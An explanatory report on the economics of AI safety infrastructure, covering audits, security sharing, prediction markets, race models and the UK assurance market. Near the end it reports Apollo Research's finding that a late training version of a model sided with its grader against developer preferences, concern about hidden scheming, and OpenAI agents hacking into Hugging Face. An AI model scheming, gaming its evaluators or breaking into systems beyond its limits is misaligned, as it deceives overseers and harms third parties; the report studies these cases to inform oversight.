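# Economic incentives for providing AI safety infrastructure: audits, security sharing and prediction markets

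## What is AI safety infrastructure, and why might markets undersupply it?

AI safety infrastructure consists of services, tools and institutions that more than one party uses to verify, constrain or forecast risky AI development. Examples include a firm that audits several AI companies, a channel through which rival companies warn each other of attacks, and a market where people trade forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The economic question is whether the people who benefit from such a service will pay for it and, if not, who will.

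AI safety infrastructure gives people outside a developer's team a way to check the team's work, limit it or anticipate future developments. The term excludes safety work that a developer does on its own models. For example, a company that trains its chatbot to refuse requests for weapons instructions is improving its own product, and its own staff decide when the product is good enough. The boundary is not always clear. A testing tool that a company writes for itself becomes infrastructure once other companies rely on it, and a contractor who privately tunes one client's model is effectively doing in-house work.

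*AI safety needs startups*, an essay from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, lists a range of products: evaluation tools, red-teaming (hiring attackers to probe a system for weaknesses), monitoring software, model certification, and insurance with terms that depend on safety. Possible buyers include frontier developers, startups that build on their models, and governments and ordinary firms that automate critical work.

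### Audits, shared warnings and forecasts

An audit is an independent check of a system or company against stated claims or standards, with access to evidence. It is one kind of assurance, the general name for services that give outsiders grounds to believe a claim, and its product is a credible opinion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information cannot replace an audit, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can see the confidential material and publish only the conclusion. The audited company is the obvious payer, which raises problems about the auditor's independence. The benefits also reach users, investors, insurers and people who have never used the product.

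Security information sharing is the exchange between firms of reports on attacks, weaknesses and defences. Firms need not pay each other much, and the main burdens are staff time and the risk of giving a rival something useful. In return, a firm gets warnings that let it fix weaknesses before attackers find them, which also benefits its customers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, describes the current flow of information between developers, deployers and infrastructure providers as fragmented.

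A prediction market trades contracts whose payout depends on a future event, so the price can be read as a probability. For example, a contract might pay $1 if an AI system passes a certain test by the end of the year. If it trades at 30 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 30%. They trade in the hope of profit, but everyone else can read the price for free. A short forum post, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, suggests that such markets could keep the public and policymakers informed about what is happening inside AI companies, partly by drawing out what insiders know, and that the important ones may need a subsidy. The post offers no data, but it identifies the likely payer as a sponsor who wants the forecast.

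### Why the price can miss the value

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early version of the argument that AI companies will spend too little on safety. If companies and customers both know how dangerous a product is, and customers care, then safer products sell for more and companies invest about the right amount. Where knowledge is imperfect, liability law and regulation can correct some of the underinvestment. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they generally don't compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because law and market pressure already penalise failures, and they judged these pressures to be weaker in AI. Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they concede may not be true. Without that advantage, companies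 have less incentive to skimp on safety.

Several standard economic ideas help explain why markets might undersupply AI safety. One is the *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is left out of its price. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that people use to make non-consensual intimate images. The victim is not part of the transaction, so the price of the system does not reflect the harm to her. Externalities can also be positive. An audit that uncovers a dangerous flaw protects bystanders who did not help pay for it.

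A *public good* is something that many people can use at once and from which non-payers cannot easily be excluded. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies this idea to the safety of AI systems themselves, since people can benefit from a safe system without paying and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Developers may therefore wait for someone else to produce the training data that makes models safer, although the paper adds that this depends on how much safety affects what consumers buy. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) makes a similar point about exploratory safety research. The costs come up front and the ideas spread to competitors, so each firm would rather another went first. (Trout works at a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.) The published price of a prediction market is also a public good, since anyone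 can read it.

Members share a *club good* and exclude everyone else from it. An example would be a bulletin of new attack methods that circulates only among subscribing AI companies. Exclusion helps fund the bulletin, because a firm that wants it has to join. Trout's main example comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators saw that one careless operator could ruin the reputation of them all, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and issues report cards. The industry's mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, sells only to members and uses the inspections in setting premiums. The operators also answered to a federal regulator that could revoke their licences, and AI companies have no close equivalent. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, could be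 a beginning, but that it has a very long way to go.

*Information asymmetry* means that the seller knows more than the buyer about quality or risk. A hospital choosing between two AI models, for example, cannot see how hard either company looked for faults. Brundage and colleagues describe how this tends to lead to adverse selection. A careful developer spends more than a careless one that makes the same claims, but the buyer has no reason to pay it more. Audits address this problem directly, which makes them easier to sell than most other safety infrastructure, though a buyer who cannot judge a model may be no better at judging an audit.

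*Moral hazard* arises when someone takes less care because another party will bear the loss. An AI company with generous insurance has less reason to prevent accidents, unless the insurer checks up on it. Expecting a government rescue has much the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that governments tend to prop up firms whose failure would threaten the economy or national security.

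### An audit that nobody buys

A hypothetical example shows how these failures can stop a worthwhile purchase. Suppose a new model has an expected harm of $100 million, meaning the average loss across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Its developer bears 20% of that through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, and other people bear the rest. An audit costs $10 million, including the fixes it leads to, and cuts the expected harm by 30%.

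The audit costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of harm, so society would gain $20 million on net. But the developer would bear only 20% of that harm, or $6 million. It would lose $4 million by paying for the audit, so it rationally declines.

In general the developer buys the audit when

*s × r × H + R > C*

where *H* is the expected harm, *s* the share the developer bears, *r* the fraction of harm the audit removes, *R* any extra revenue from customers who prefer an audited model, and *C* the cost. With the other numbers fixed, the decision flips if the developer's share rises above one third, if customers pay more than $4 million extra, or if the audit costs less than $6 million.

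| Case | Harm avoided by developer | Extra revenue | Audit cost | Developer's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $6m | $0 | $10m | −$4m |
| Developer bears 40% of harm | $12m | $0 | $10m | +$2m |
| Customers pay $5m more | $6m | $5m | $10m | +$1m |
| Audit costs $5m | $6m | $0 | $5m | +$1m |

Each of these changes has a drawback. Customers will pay extra to protect themselves, but they have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Cheaper audits may be worse. Brundage and colleagues expect costs to rise with the level of confidence an audit provides. If the $5 million audit removed only 15% of the harm, it would save the developer $3 million, which is less than its price, so the developer would decline again.

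The effect of stricter liability is less simple than it looks in the table, because it depends on why the company bears only 20% of the expected loss. Suppose the $100 million represents a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, and the company has $2 billion. Even if the law already holds it responsible for all the damage, it cannot lose more than $2 billion, so its expected loss is capped at $20 million and stricter liability changes nothing. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion and found that giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay it, while many startups plausibly could not. Trout concluded that, for the industry as a whole, other distortions, including the race for market share, matter at least as much.

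That race fits into the same formula. If the audit delays the model's release and $15 million in profit goes to a rival, the developer's cost rises to $25 million. Even a company that bore 80% of the harm would then turn the audit down, because it would save only $24 million. For society, the $15 million is mostly a transfer between companies, provided the rival's model is about as good and as safe. A rule that delayed every developer equally would remove much of this cost, which no developer can do alone. Formal models that rely less on invented numbers reach related results. For example, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a company supplying a model to other businesses may underinvest in safety because it is not fully compensated for the value its safety work creates.

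### Can markets direct AI safety?

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that the debate about governing AI has concentrated too heavily on regulation, and they propose four market channels to work alongside it: insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence. In the example, each channel shifts some of the missing $80 million back towards the developer. An insurer that expects to pay claims charges a risky company more, and auditors supply the evidence for setting that price. A large buyer, such as a government department, can refuse to purchase unaudited systems, and investors can look into a company's risks before investing. Tomei and colleagues also want companies to disclose risks in a standard form that outsiders can compare, which would make all four channels work better. They treat AI risk as a market failure and accept that market forces alone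 cannot adequately protect society.

Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, an independent product tester, as evidence that companies will pay for certification without being legally required to when shoppers avoid uncertified goods. Reputation can also give AI companies a reason to invest in safety, since a company that expects to be in business for decades has a lot to lose by releasing something dangerous.

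Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt that markets will supply enough AI safety infrastructure. Private firms have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Insurers cannot price claims that victims cannot bring, and buyers will not demand protection from damage that will affect someone else years later. Responsibility for an AI system is also shared among the model's developer, the application's developer, the business that deploys it and the user, so it is unclear whom the courts would hold liable. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence about how well these work over the long term.

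Both positions start from market failure, but they differ over how much of the harm can ever appear on somebody's balance sheet. The answer probably varies with the kind of harm. Trout distinguishes ordinary product faults from rare catastrophes. A chatbot that invents facts annoys paying customers, so a company that fixes the problem will win business from its competitors. Companies have no such reliable reward for preventing a disaster that may never happen.

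Trout argues that companies neglect catastrophic risks, citing press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence is suggestive at best, because neither item compares what companies spend on safety with what they ought to spend. The first *International AI Safety Report* said in 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking.

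*AI safety needs startups* concedes that markets are "terrible at pricing safety" but argues that for-profit companies may still be the best way to deploy it widely, because the alternatives lack the money, customer feedback and distribution. On that view, the state might have to create the demand while private firms meet it. Early aviation is a loose precedent. Brundage and colleagues recount that industry leaders championed the 1926 US law requiring some aircraft certification, because they believed flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

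## When does it pay an AI company to invest in safety or to prove it?

Investing in safety can pay off for a company by preventing losses it would otherwise bear. It can also win customers, but only if they believe the product is safer, which usually requires some proof. Economists have modelled both incentives and how a race between companies can outweigh them.

### A model provider and its business customers

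Tsoy studies a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose customer service chatbots all run on the same model. If a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, and the provider bears none of that cost directly. Events unfold in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
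2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using data from its own business.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider knows it can bargain for part of the money that a safer model will save the agencies. This gives it a reason to invest in safety even though accidents cost it nothing.

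An agency's cost of handling one booking is

*c = a + b / N^β*

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the added cost of accidents before any extra safety training, *N* is the effective amount of safety data, and *β* sets how fast accidents fall as the data grows. Tsoy takes this shape from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI models make fewer errors as their training data increases. The effective amount of data is

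*N = k + (n + 1)^ρ*

where *k* is the number of examples the agency collects and *n* the number the provider collects. Because *ρ* lies between 0 and 1, the provider's general examples help less than the agency's own.

Suppose *a* is $20, *b* is $10, and *β* and *ρ* are both one half. The provider has collected about 10,000 examples, which are worth 100 of the agency's own. If the agency adds none, its cost per booking is 20 + 10/√100, or $21. If it collects 300, *N* rises to 400 and the cost falls to $20.50. Another 2,100 would lower the cost to $20.20. Now suppose each example costs the agency $5, and each dollar off the cost of a booking adds $8,000 to its profit. The first 300 examples cost $1,500 and earn $4,000. The next 2,100 cost $10,500 and earn only $2,400. The agency does best by collecting exactly 300 examples, which brings *N* to 400.

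Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes client firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with lower costs takes customers from its rivals, so most of its gain is not a gain for the industry as a whole. With ten agencies offering moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each would stop at 400 in this example, while a cartel would stop at about 160.

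Investing more than a cartel would is a low standard. Tsoy also uses a benchmark that includes what consumers gain from the service, and under strong competition firms still invest more than the benchmark level. But that benchmark leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. An appendix adds this harm, which can raise or lower the benchmark level, because a less safe service costs more to run and sells less, so it has fewer chances to cause harm. Another drawback of competition is that each additional rival reduces the profit a firm has at stake, and therefore the amount it wants to spend on safety.

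In Tsoy's model, the provider underinvests because it pays the full cost of improving its training but receives only part of the saving. Suppose it can add examples for 12.5 cents each. Another 30,000 would cost $3,750 and double the value of its training to each agency, from 100 examples to 200. Ten agencies could then each collect 100 fewer, saving $5,000 altogether, so the industry would come out $1,250 ahead. But if the provider can bargain for only half of the saving, through higher subscription fees, it would get $2,500 and lose $1,250, so it doesn't add the examples.

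In this example, though, the chatbots end up equally safe either way, because the agencies fill the gap up to 400. The provider's reluctance wastes money, but it would reduce safety only if the provider would otherwise have trained the model beyond the level where the agencies stop. Shifting existing liability from the agencies to the provider doesn't change safety in the model either, since the provider recovers the cost through its fees.

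All of this concerns ordinary errors, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes. A travel agency can work out what small accidents cost because it sees many of them, but nobody has comparable data for a disaster that has never happened.

### How a weak rule can backfire

In Tsoy's model, a well-enforced minimum standard never reduces safety investment, although a strict one may drive companies out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak regulation can reduce safety. In its model, a creator builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The creator then raises safety from zero, and the specialist may raise it further. Revenue grows in proportion to final safety, and each company's cost grows with the square of the improvement it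 makes, so splitting the work costs less than leaving it all to one company.

The table uses the numbers from their simplest cases, where every cost and revenue parameter is 1, and assumes that the companies share revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety after creator's work | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
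| Creator must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Final safety is 0.5 without a rule, but requiring the specialist to reach 0.49 lowers it to 0.49. The creator knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it does no safety work. The specialist does all of it, makes almost no profit, and stops at the legal minimum. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this one-dimensional version, for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on specialists backfires. A rule set at or above the unregulated level of safety cannot backfire in this way.

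Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters a lot. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares before the creator starts work, so a creator that does little safety work keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, they bargain afterwards, so a provider that has done little gets a lower fee. Whether a weak rule backfires in practice may therefore depend on whether client firms can tell how much safety work the provider has done, and pay less when it has done little.

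In the bottom row of the table, rules on both companies double safety and raise both profits. The companies could not achieve this through promises alone, because once the creator has reached 0.5, the specialist would rather stop at 0.75, where it would earn about 0.31. The creator can foresee this, so it won't do its part. A rule makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

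### The 37% rule

Tsoy's cost curve has the same mathematical form as one in a much older model of computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and let *L* be the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. The expected loss is then *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the probability of success from *v* to *S(z, v)*, and the firm chooses *z* to maximise

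*[v − S(z, v)] L − z*

A company should stop adding to its security spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps less than the one before and that no amount of money buys perfect security.

For example, suppose a firm faces an expected loss of $10 million and can halve it by spending $2.5 million. On one of Gordon and Loeb's curves, spending another $2.5 million would only reduce the loss to $3.3 million. That saves $1.7 million, less than the amount spent, so the firm should stop at the first $2.5 million, or 25% of the original expected loss. For two broad families of curves, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and it is usually well below that. They also find that a firm may be right to spend little on its most vulnerable information, because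 protecting it can be too expensive.

The 37% ceiling does not always hold. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which depart considerably from the original assumptions. Willemson keeps those assumptions and still finds curves on which a firm should spend almost 50% of its expected loss. Without one technical condition on the curve's smoothness, the figure can approach 100%. For example, if $9 million would remove nearly all of a $10 million expected loss, and the last dollar reduces the loss about as much as the first, the firm should spend the $9 million. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and finds that the defender's best spending is then generally well above Gordon and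 Loeb's figure.

A bigger difficulty for AI companies is that the rule covers only the firm's own loss. The developer in the earlier audit example bore $20 million of a $100 million expected harm. Under the 37% rule, it would spend at most $7.4 million on prevention, or about 7% of the total expected harm. Gordon and Loeb also say their model is not meant for catastrophic losses, because it treats the firm as indifferent between a gamble and its average outcome, which is unrealistic when the loss could be ruinous.

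*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates the value of removing the risk. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. The calculation doesn't establish that anyone knows how to remove the risk, and no company could collect such a sum from the people it protected.

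### Why good companies might prove their quality

This section has so far assumed that customers know how safe a company's product is. When they don't, the market can suffer from adverse selection, which the economist George Akerlof described in a 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. For example, a hospital might be offered four AI models that it cannot tell apart. Depending on how safe they are, the models are worth $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 to the hospital, and each costs its developer $5,000 less than that to supply. All four sales would be worthwhile. But the hospital will pay only the average value, $70,000, and at that price the developers of the two safest models would lose money, so they withdraw. The average value of the remaining models is $50,000, which is less than the $60,000 model costs to supply, so its developer withdraws too, and only the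 least safe model is sold.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how disclosure can reverse this. Suppose developers can prove their models' quality at no cost. The developer with the best model does so and sells it for $100,000, instead of the $70,000 the hospital had offered. The remaining models are worth $60,000 on average, so the owner of the $80,000 model proves its quality too. That lowers the average to $50,000, and the owner of the $60,000 model does the same. The hospital can then infer that the last model is worth $40,000, even if its developer discloses nothing. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked fully, good AI companies would buy audits without being required to.

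Whether an AI company profits from investing in safety or proving it depends on several conditions. The company must know how safe its product is, and buyers must know that it knows. Proof must be cheap and hard to fake. Buyers must also agree on what counts as safer, be willing to pay for it, and assume the worst about a company that says nothing.

AI developers often don't know how safe their models are, so the first condition doesn't hold. A company that never tested its model for a dangerous ability has no bad result to hide. If buyers can't tell whether a silent company skipped the test or got a bad result, they can infer less from its silence, and a company that fears a bad result has a reason not to test. Not having tested would be a weaker excuse if everyone knew that the test was quick and cheap.

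Evidence of safety is easier to fake than the textbook model assumes. A developer that publishes its own test scores has chosen the tests, the conditions and often the timing. An outside audit is supposed to fix this, provided the auditor is competent and honest.

Proof also costs money, and even a modest cost can keep the process from starting. In the example, a developer that proves its quality makes $5,000 per sale before paying for the proof. If the proof costs the equivalent of $6,000 per sale, none of the four developers will buy it, and the market shrinks back to the worst model. AI companies may also face delays and the exposure of trade secrets, on top of the auditor's fee. These burdens are largely fixed, so a company with a million customers can bear them more easily than a startup with ten.

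Buyers don't share one scale of quality either. Laufer and colleagues observe that reasonable concerns about a chatbot for medical screening might not apply to a similar tool for word processing. A developer can disclose only the results on which it does well, and each buyer has to work out which missing results matter. A more serious obstacle is that customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Unravelling only pushes developers to disclose information that affects the price, so a developer gains little by proving to a hospital that its model can't help somebody build a weapon.

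A purchasing department that sends every supplier the same questions can notice when one leaves an answer blank, but most people choosing a chatbot will not notice what a company leaves out. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate. They add that waiting for accidents to reveal the unsafe products leaves customers and the public exposed in the meantime. AI companies therefore seem most likely to prove voluntarily that their products are safe when large business customers worry about faults that would hurt the customers themselves.

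### What a race does to these incentives

When companies are rewarded for finishing first, investing in safety can put them at a disadvantage. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every company no matter which one caused it. In the model, as the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a greater chance of disaster.

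With enough competitors, companies go on racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies can enter a race for a prize worth $30 billion, and each entrant adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost every company $100 billion. If the other nine enter, the tenth gains a one-in-ten chance of the prize, worth $3 billion, and adds $2 billion to its own expected loss by entering. It is $1 billion better off than if it had stayed out, because it faces the risk from the other nine either way. So all ten enter, and each has an expected net loss of $17 billion.

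Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every company more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but the effect on risk depends on the number of competitors. When there are few, better-funded companies can be safer because they can afford safety work alongside development. A simple tax on computing power may therefore not reduce risk in some markets.

According to the university's own account (UChicago Harris, 2026), if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and spending more on safety, its competitors should respond by slowing down too, and all of them may end up better off. But competitors have no reason to respond to a promise they cannot check, so they may be among the most interested readers of an audit.

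Ethan Bueno de Mesquita concludes that companies may call for common rules out of self-interest, because the rules would relieve the pressure to keep up with competitors. Companies have made such calls. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents. In the Chicago model, concern for safety is hard to separate from self-interest, because having fewer companies in the field can both make it safer and benefit those already in it.

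How far rivals would follow a cautious company is disputed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calibrates a model in which three companies race through a period when AI increasingly does its own research. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen only to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down somewhat and the industry gets part of the benefit. Requiring each company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, only reduces the risk to about 54% if they remain free to race.

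Gan took the 18-month and 75% inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. The comparison between policies is more informative, though it also depends on the assumptions. Gan attributes the gap in risk to the contest for first place and each company's disregard for harm to the others. On average, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap when the assumed risk at full speed is 75%, and for 44% when it is 25%.

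Fudenberg and Koh are somewhat more hopeful about restraint without government. In their model, two companies can see and respond to each other's progress, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. When the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and when the danger is high enough, racing at full speed no longer is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, reaches almost the opposite result: greater danger widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy AI despite expecting to lose by it. The prize probably explains much of the difference. In the 2025 paper the winner takes nearly everything, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let both companies keep earning as long as there is no disaster. Trout reports that some people in the industry see the race as winner-take-all and believe the winner will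 decide the fate of humanity. If they act on that belief, the 2025 model may be a better guide to their behavior, even if the belief is wrong.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to show restraint. Independent checks on unreleased AI models are therefore valuable for a reason that has little to do with customers.

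In 2019, Askell and colleagues described responsible AI development as a collective action problem: many companies would prefer to be more careful, but each fears being careful alone. They identify five conditions that make cooperation easier: companies trust one another, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by refusing to cooperate when others do. Their analysis deliberately assumes the worst case, in which companies seek only profit, although employees and managers often care about the effects of their work. They also doubt that the race must have an end. In an endless race, a company with a comfortable lead has less reason to trade safety for speed than closely matched companies do.

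Audits mainly build trust and ease a company's fear of being the only one to keep a promise. They do much less to reduce the rewards for breaking that promise. Gan makes this point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The audits may lower risk by encouraging more safety work, but the accord doesn't limit speed, and in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

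## Who buys AI safety services today?

Companies that use AI appear to be the main paying customers for assurance. A bank that adopts a faulty chatbot has to handle the complaints itself, so it has a reason to pay to have the chatbot checked first. Checks on catastrophic risk, such as whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, rely much more on donors and public institutes.

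### Companies that use AI

The best official figures come from the UK. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, more than 524 companies work in the country's AI assurance market, and their gross value added in 2024 was about £1.01 billion. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy from other firms, so their sales were higher. The company count comes from research that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in 2024.

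Most of these firms are not specialist AI auditors. Whittaker's *AI assurance*, a law firm's summary of the DSIT research, counts 84 specialised companies, up from 17 in an earlier count. The other 440 or so sell assurance alongside something else. BCS's *What is AI assurance* puts employment at about 12,572 people, or 24 per firm. The roadmap also describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. The £1.01 billion figure is therefore a poor guide to spending on independent audits. It is a worse guide to spending on catastrophic risk, because much of what companies buy is help with ordinary problems. Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* describes the industry's work as checking that AI systems operate as intended, with a focus on fairness, transparency and privacy.

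Cybersecurity is a much larger industry. Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity sector revenue reaches £14.7 billion in UK* reports 2,603 firms, about 69,600 full-time jobs and £9.1 billion in gross value added, nine times the figure for AI assurance. The two industries overlap. AI Shield Daily (2026), a blog, reports from the same government survey that 111 UK firms sell security products or services built for AI systems, 68% more than a year earlier, and that 32 of them specialise in them. More sellers don't necessarily mean more sales, but growth in sales would make sense. A company whose AI system leaks customer records suffers much of the damage, so it benefits from the protection it buys.

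Pinsent Masons reports an official projection that the AI assurance market will reach £6.5 billion by 2035. The later roadmap projects over £18.8 billion, nearly three times as much, if the barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. Both forecasts start from the same baseline of 524 firms and roughly £1 billion. Reaching the lower figure would take growth of about 18% a year for 11 years, and reaching the higher one would take about 30%. Gross value added in UK cybersecurity, a much more established market, grew by 17% in the latest year, so even the lower forecast assumes more than a decade of growth at about that pace. The higher forecast is best read as what might happen if nearly everything goes well.

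There is less evidence for other countries. The trade body techUK says in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* that, relative to the size of each economy, the UK market is already larger than those of the US, Germany and France. A trade body has an interest in saying so, but if techUK is right, scaling up the UK figures would overstate the world market.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed and tried out a service of the kind a company might buy. The assessor first identifies who is responsible for each stage of an AI system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews each group, including the people who use the system and those it affects, scores the work against a list of good practices, and writes a report with recommendations.

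Kim and colleagues applied this method to a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experienced practitioners. The results gave early evidence that the method is usable in quite different organisations and can find problems specific to each system. The results also showed that assessors need flexibility and that timing matters, since problems are usually cheaper to fix early.

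Two pilots and six interviews can't establish that the service makes AI systems safer, and Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. They also tested whether the method works, not whether anyone would pay for it. They present assurance as constructive and potentially voluntary, in contrast to audits that look for violations after the fact. Clients may find this more pleasant, but they still need a reason to sign up for a voluntary service. In the housing example, applicants have the most to gain from a careful check, but they wouldn't commission it.

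### Frontier developers

Frontier developers use outside evaluators to look for dangerous capabilities, attack their safeguards and review their reasoning about risk. Outsiders cannot easily total what developers spend on this work. In a survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluations were done under custom, confidential contracts, and that some developers did not name the evaluators in their public reports. Most evaluators had only the access that any customer has. Those with more access depended on the company's goodwill for it, and sometimes for funding too.

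Some of the most useful safety work happens largely outside a conventional market. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model would commit sabotage.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), wants outsiders to examine how a model is trained as well as the finished product. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo reasons that a tendency to scheme might emerge partway through training and become hidden before the final version, which is the one everybody tests. Apollo has tested intermediate versions of an OpenAI model before its safety training. In one scenario involving breaking a promise, a late version sided with whoever was grading it against the developer's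 preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Testing only the released model would have missed this change, though the change doesn't show that the released model was scheming.

Such an assessment could run alongside training, so the developer would not have to delay its release and lose customers to a rival. But Apollo doubts that developers will buy it as help with debugging. They already look for faults that hurt their products, and their own engineers know the systems better than any outsider. Outsiders are most useful for the problems that developers have the least reason to examine. Here again, the work benefits society more than the developer, and a cheaper or quicker service would not change that.

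A serious incident might raise commercial demand for AI safety services. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Firms with valuable systems might now want protection against other people's AI agents, and firms that use their own agents might want proof that those agents stay within the limits set for them.

MINT Lab describes a call for more scrutiny but not a rise in sales. Michael Chen, an adviser on AI to California's emergency services office, asked for a "third-party deep dive" into the findings about how the agents had come to misbehave. In an earlier outside review, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training, which Apollo wants outsiders to see. If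 the incident creates a lasting market, security software for possible victims will probably be easier to sell than outside reviews.

### Four levels of audit

A buyer needs to know what an audit covers, because "audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to years of supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident the auditor can be in its conclusions. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since the auditor could be very confident that the company's safeguards are very poor.

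| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can detect | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its safety filters and some internal information | Some errors, while relying heavily on what the company says | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Several key systems with safeguards removed, samples of training records, incident reports and staff across the company | More errors, but probably not deliberate fraud | Expected by early to mid-2026, with investment |
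| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and any area of concern | Subtle errors and some deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, computing hardware and governance as a whole | Active attempts to deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |

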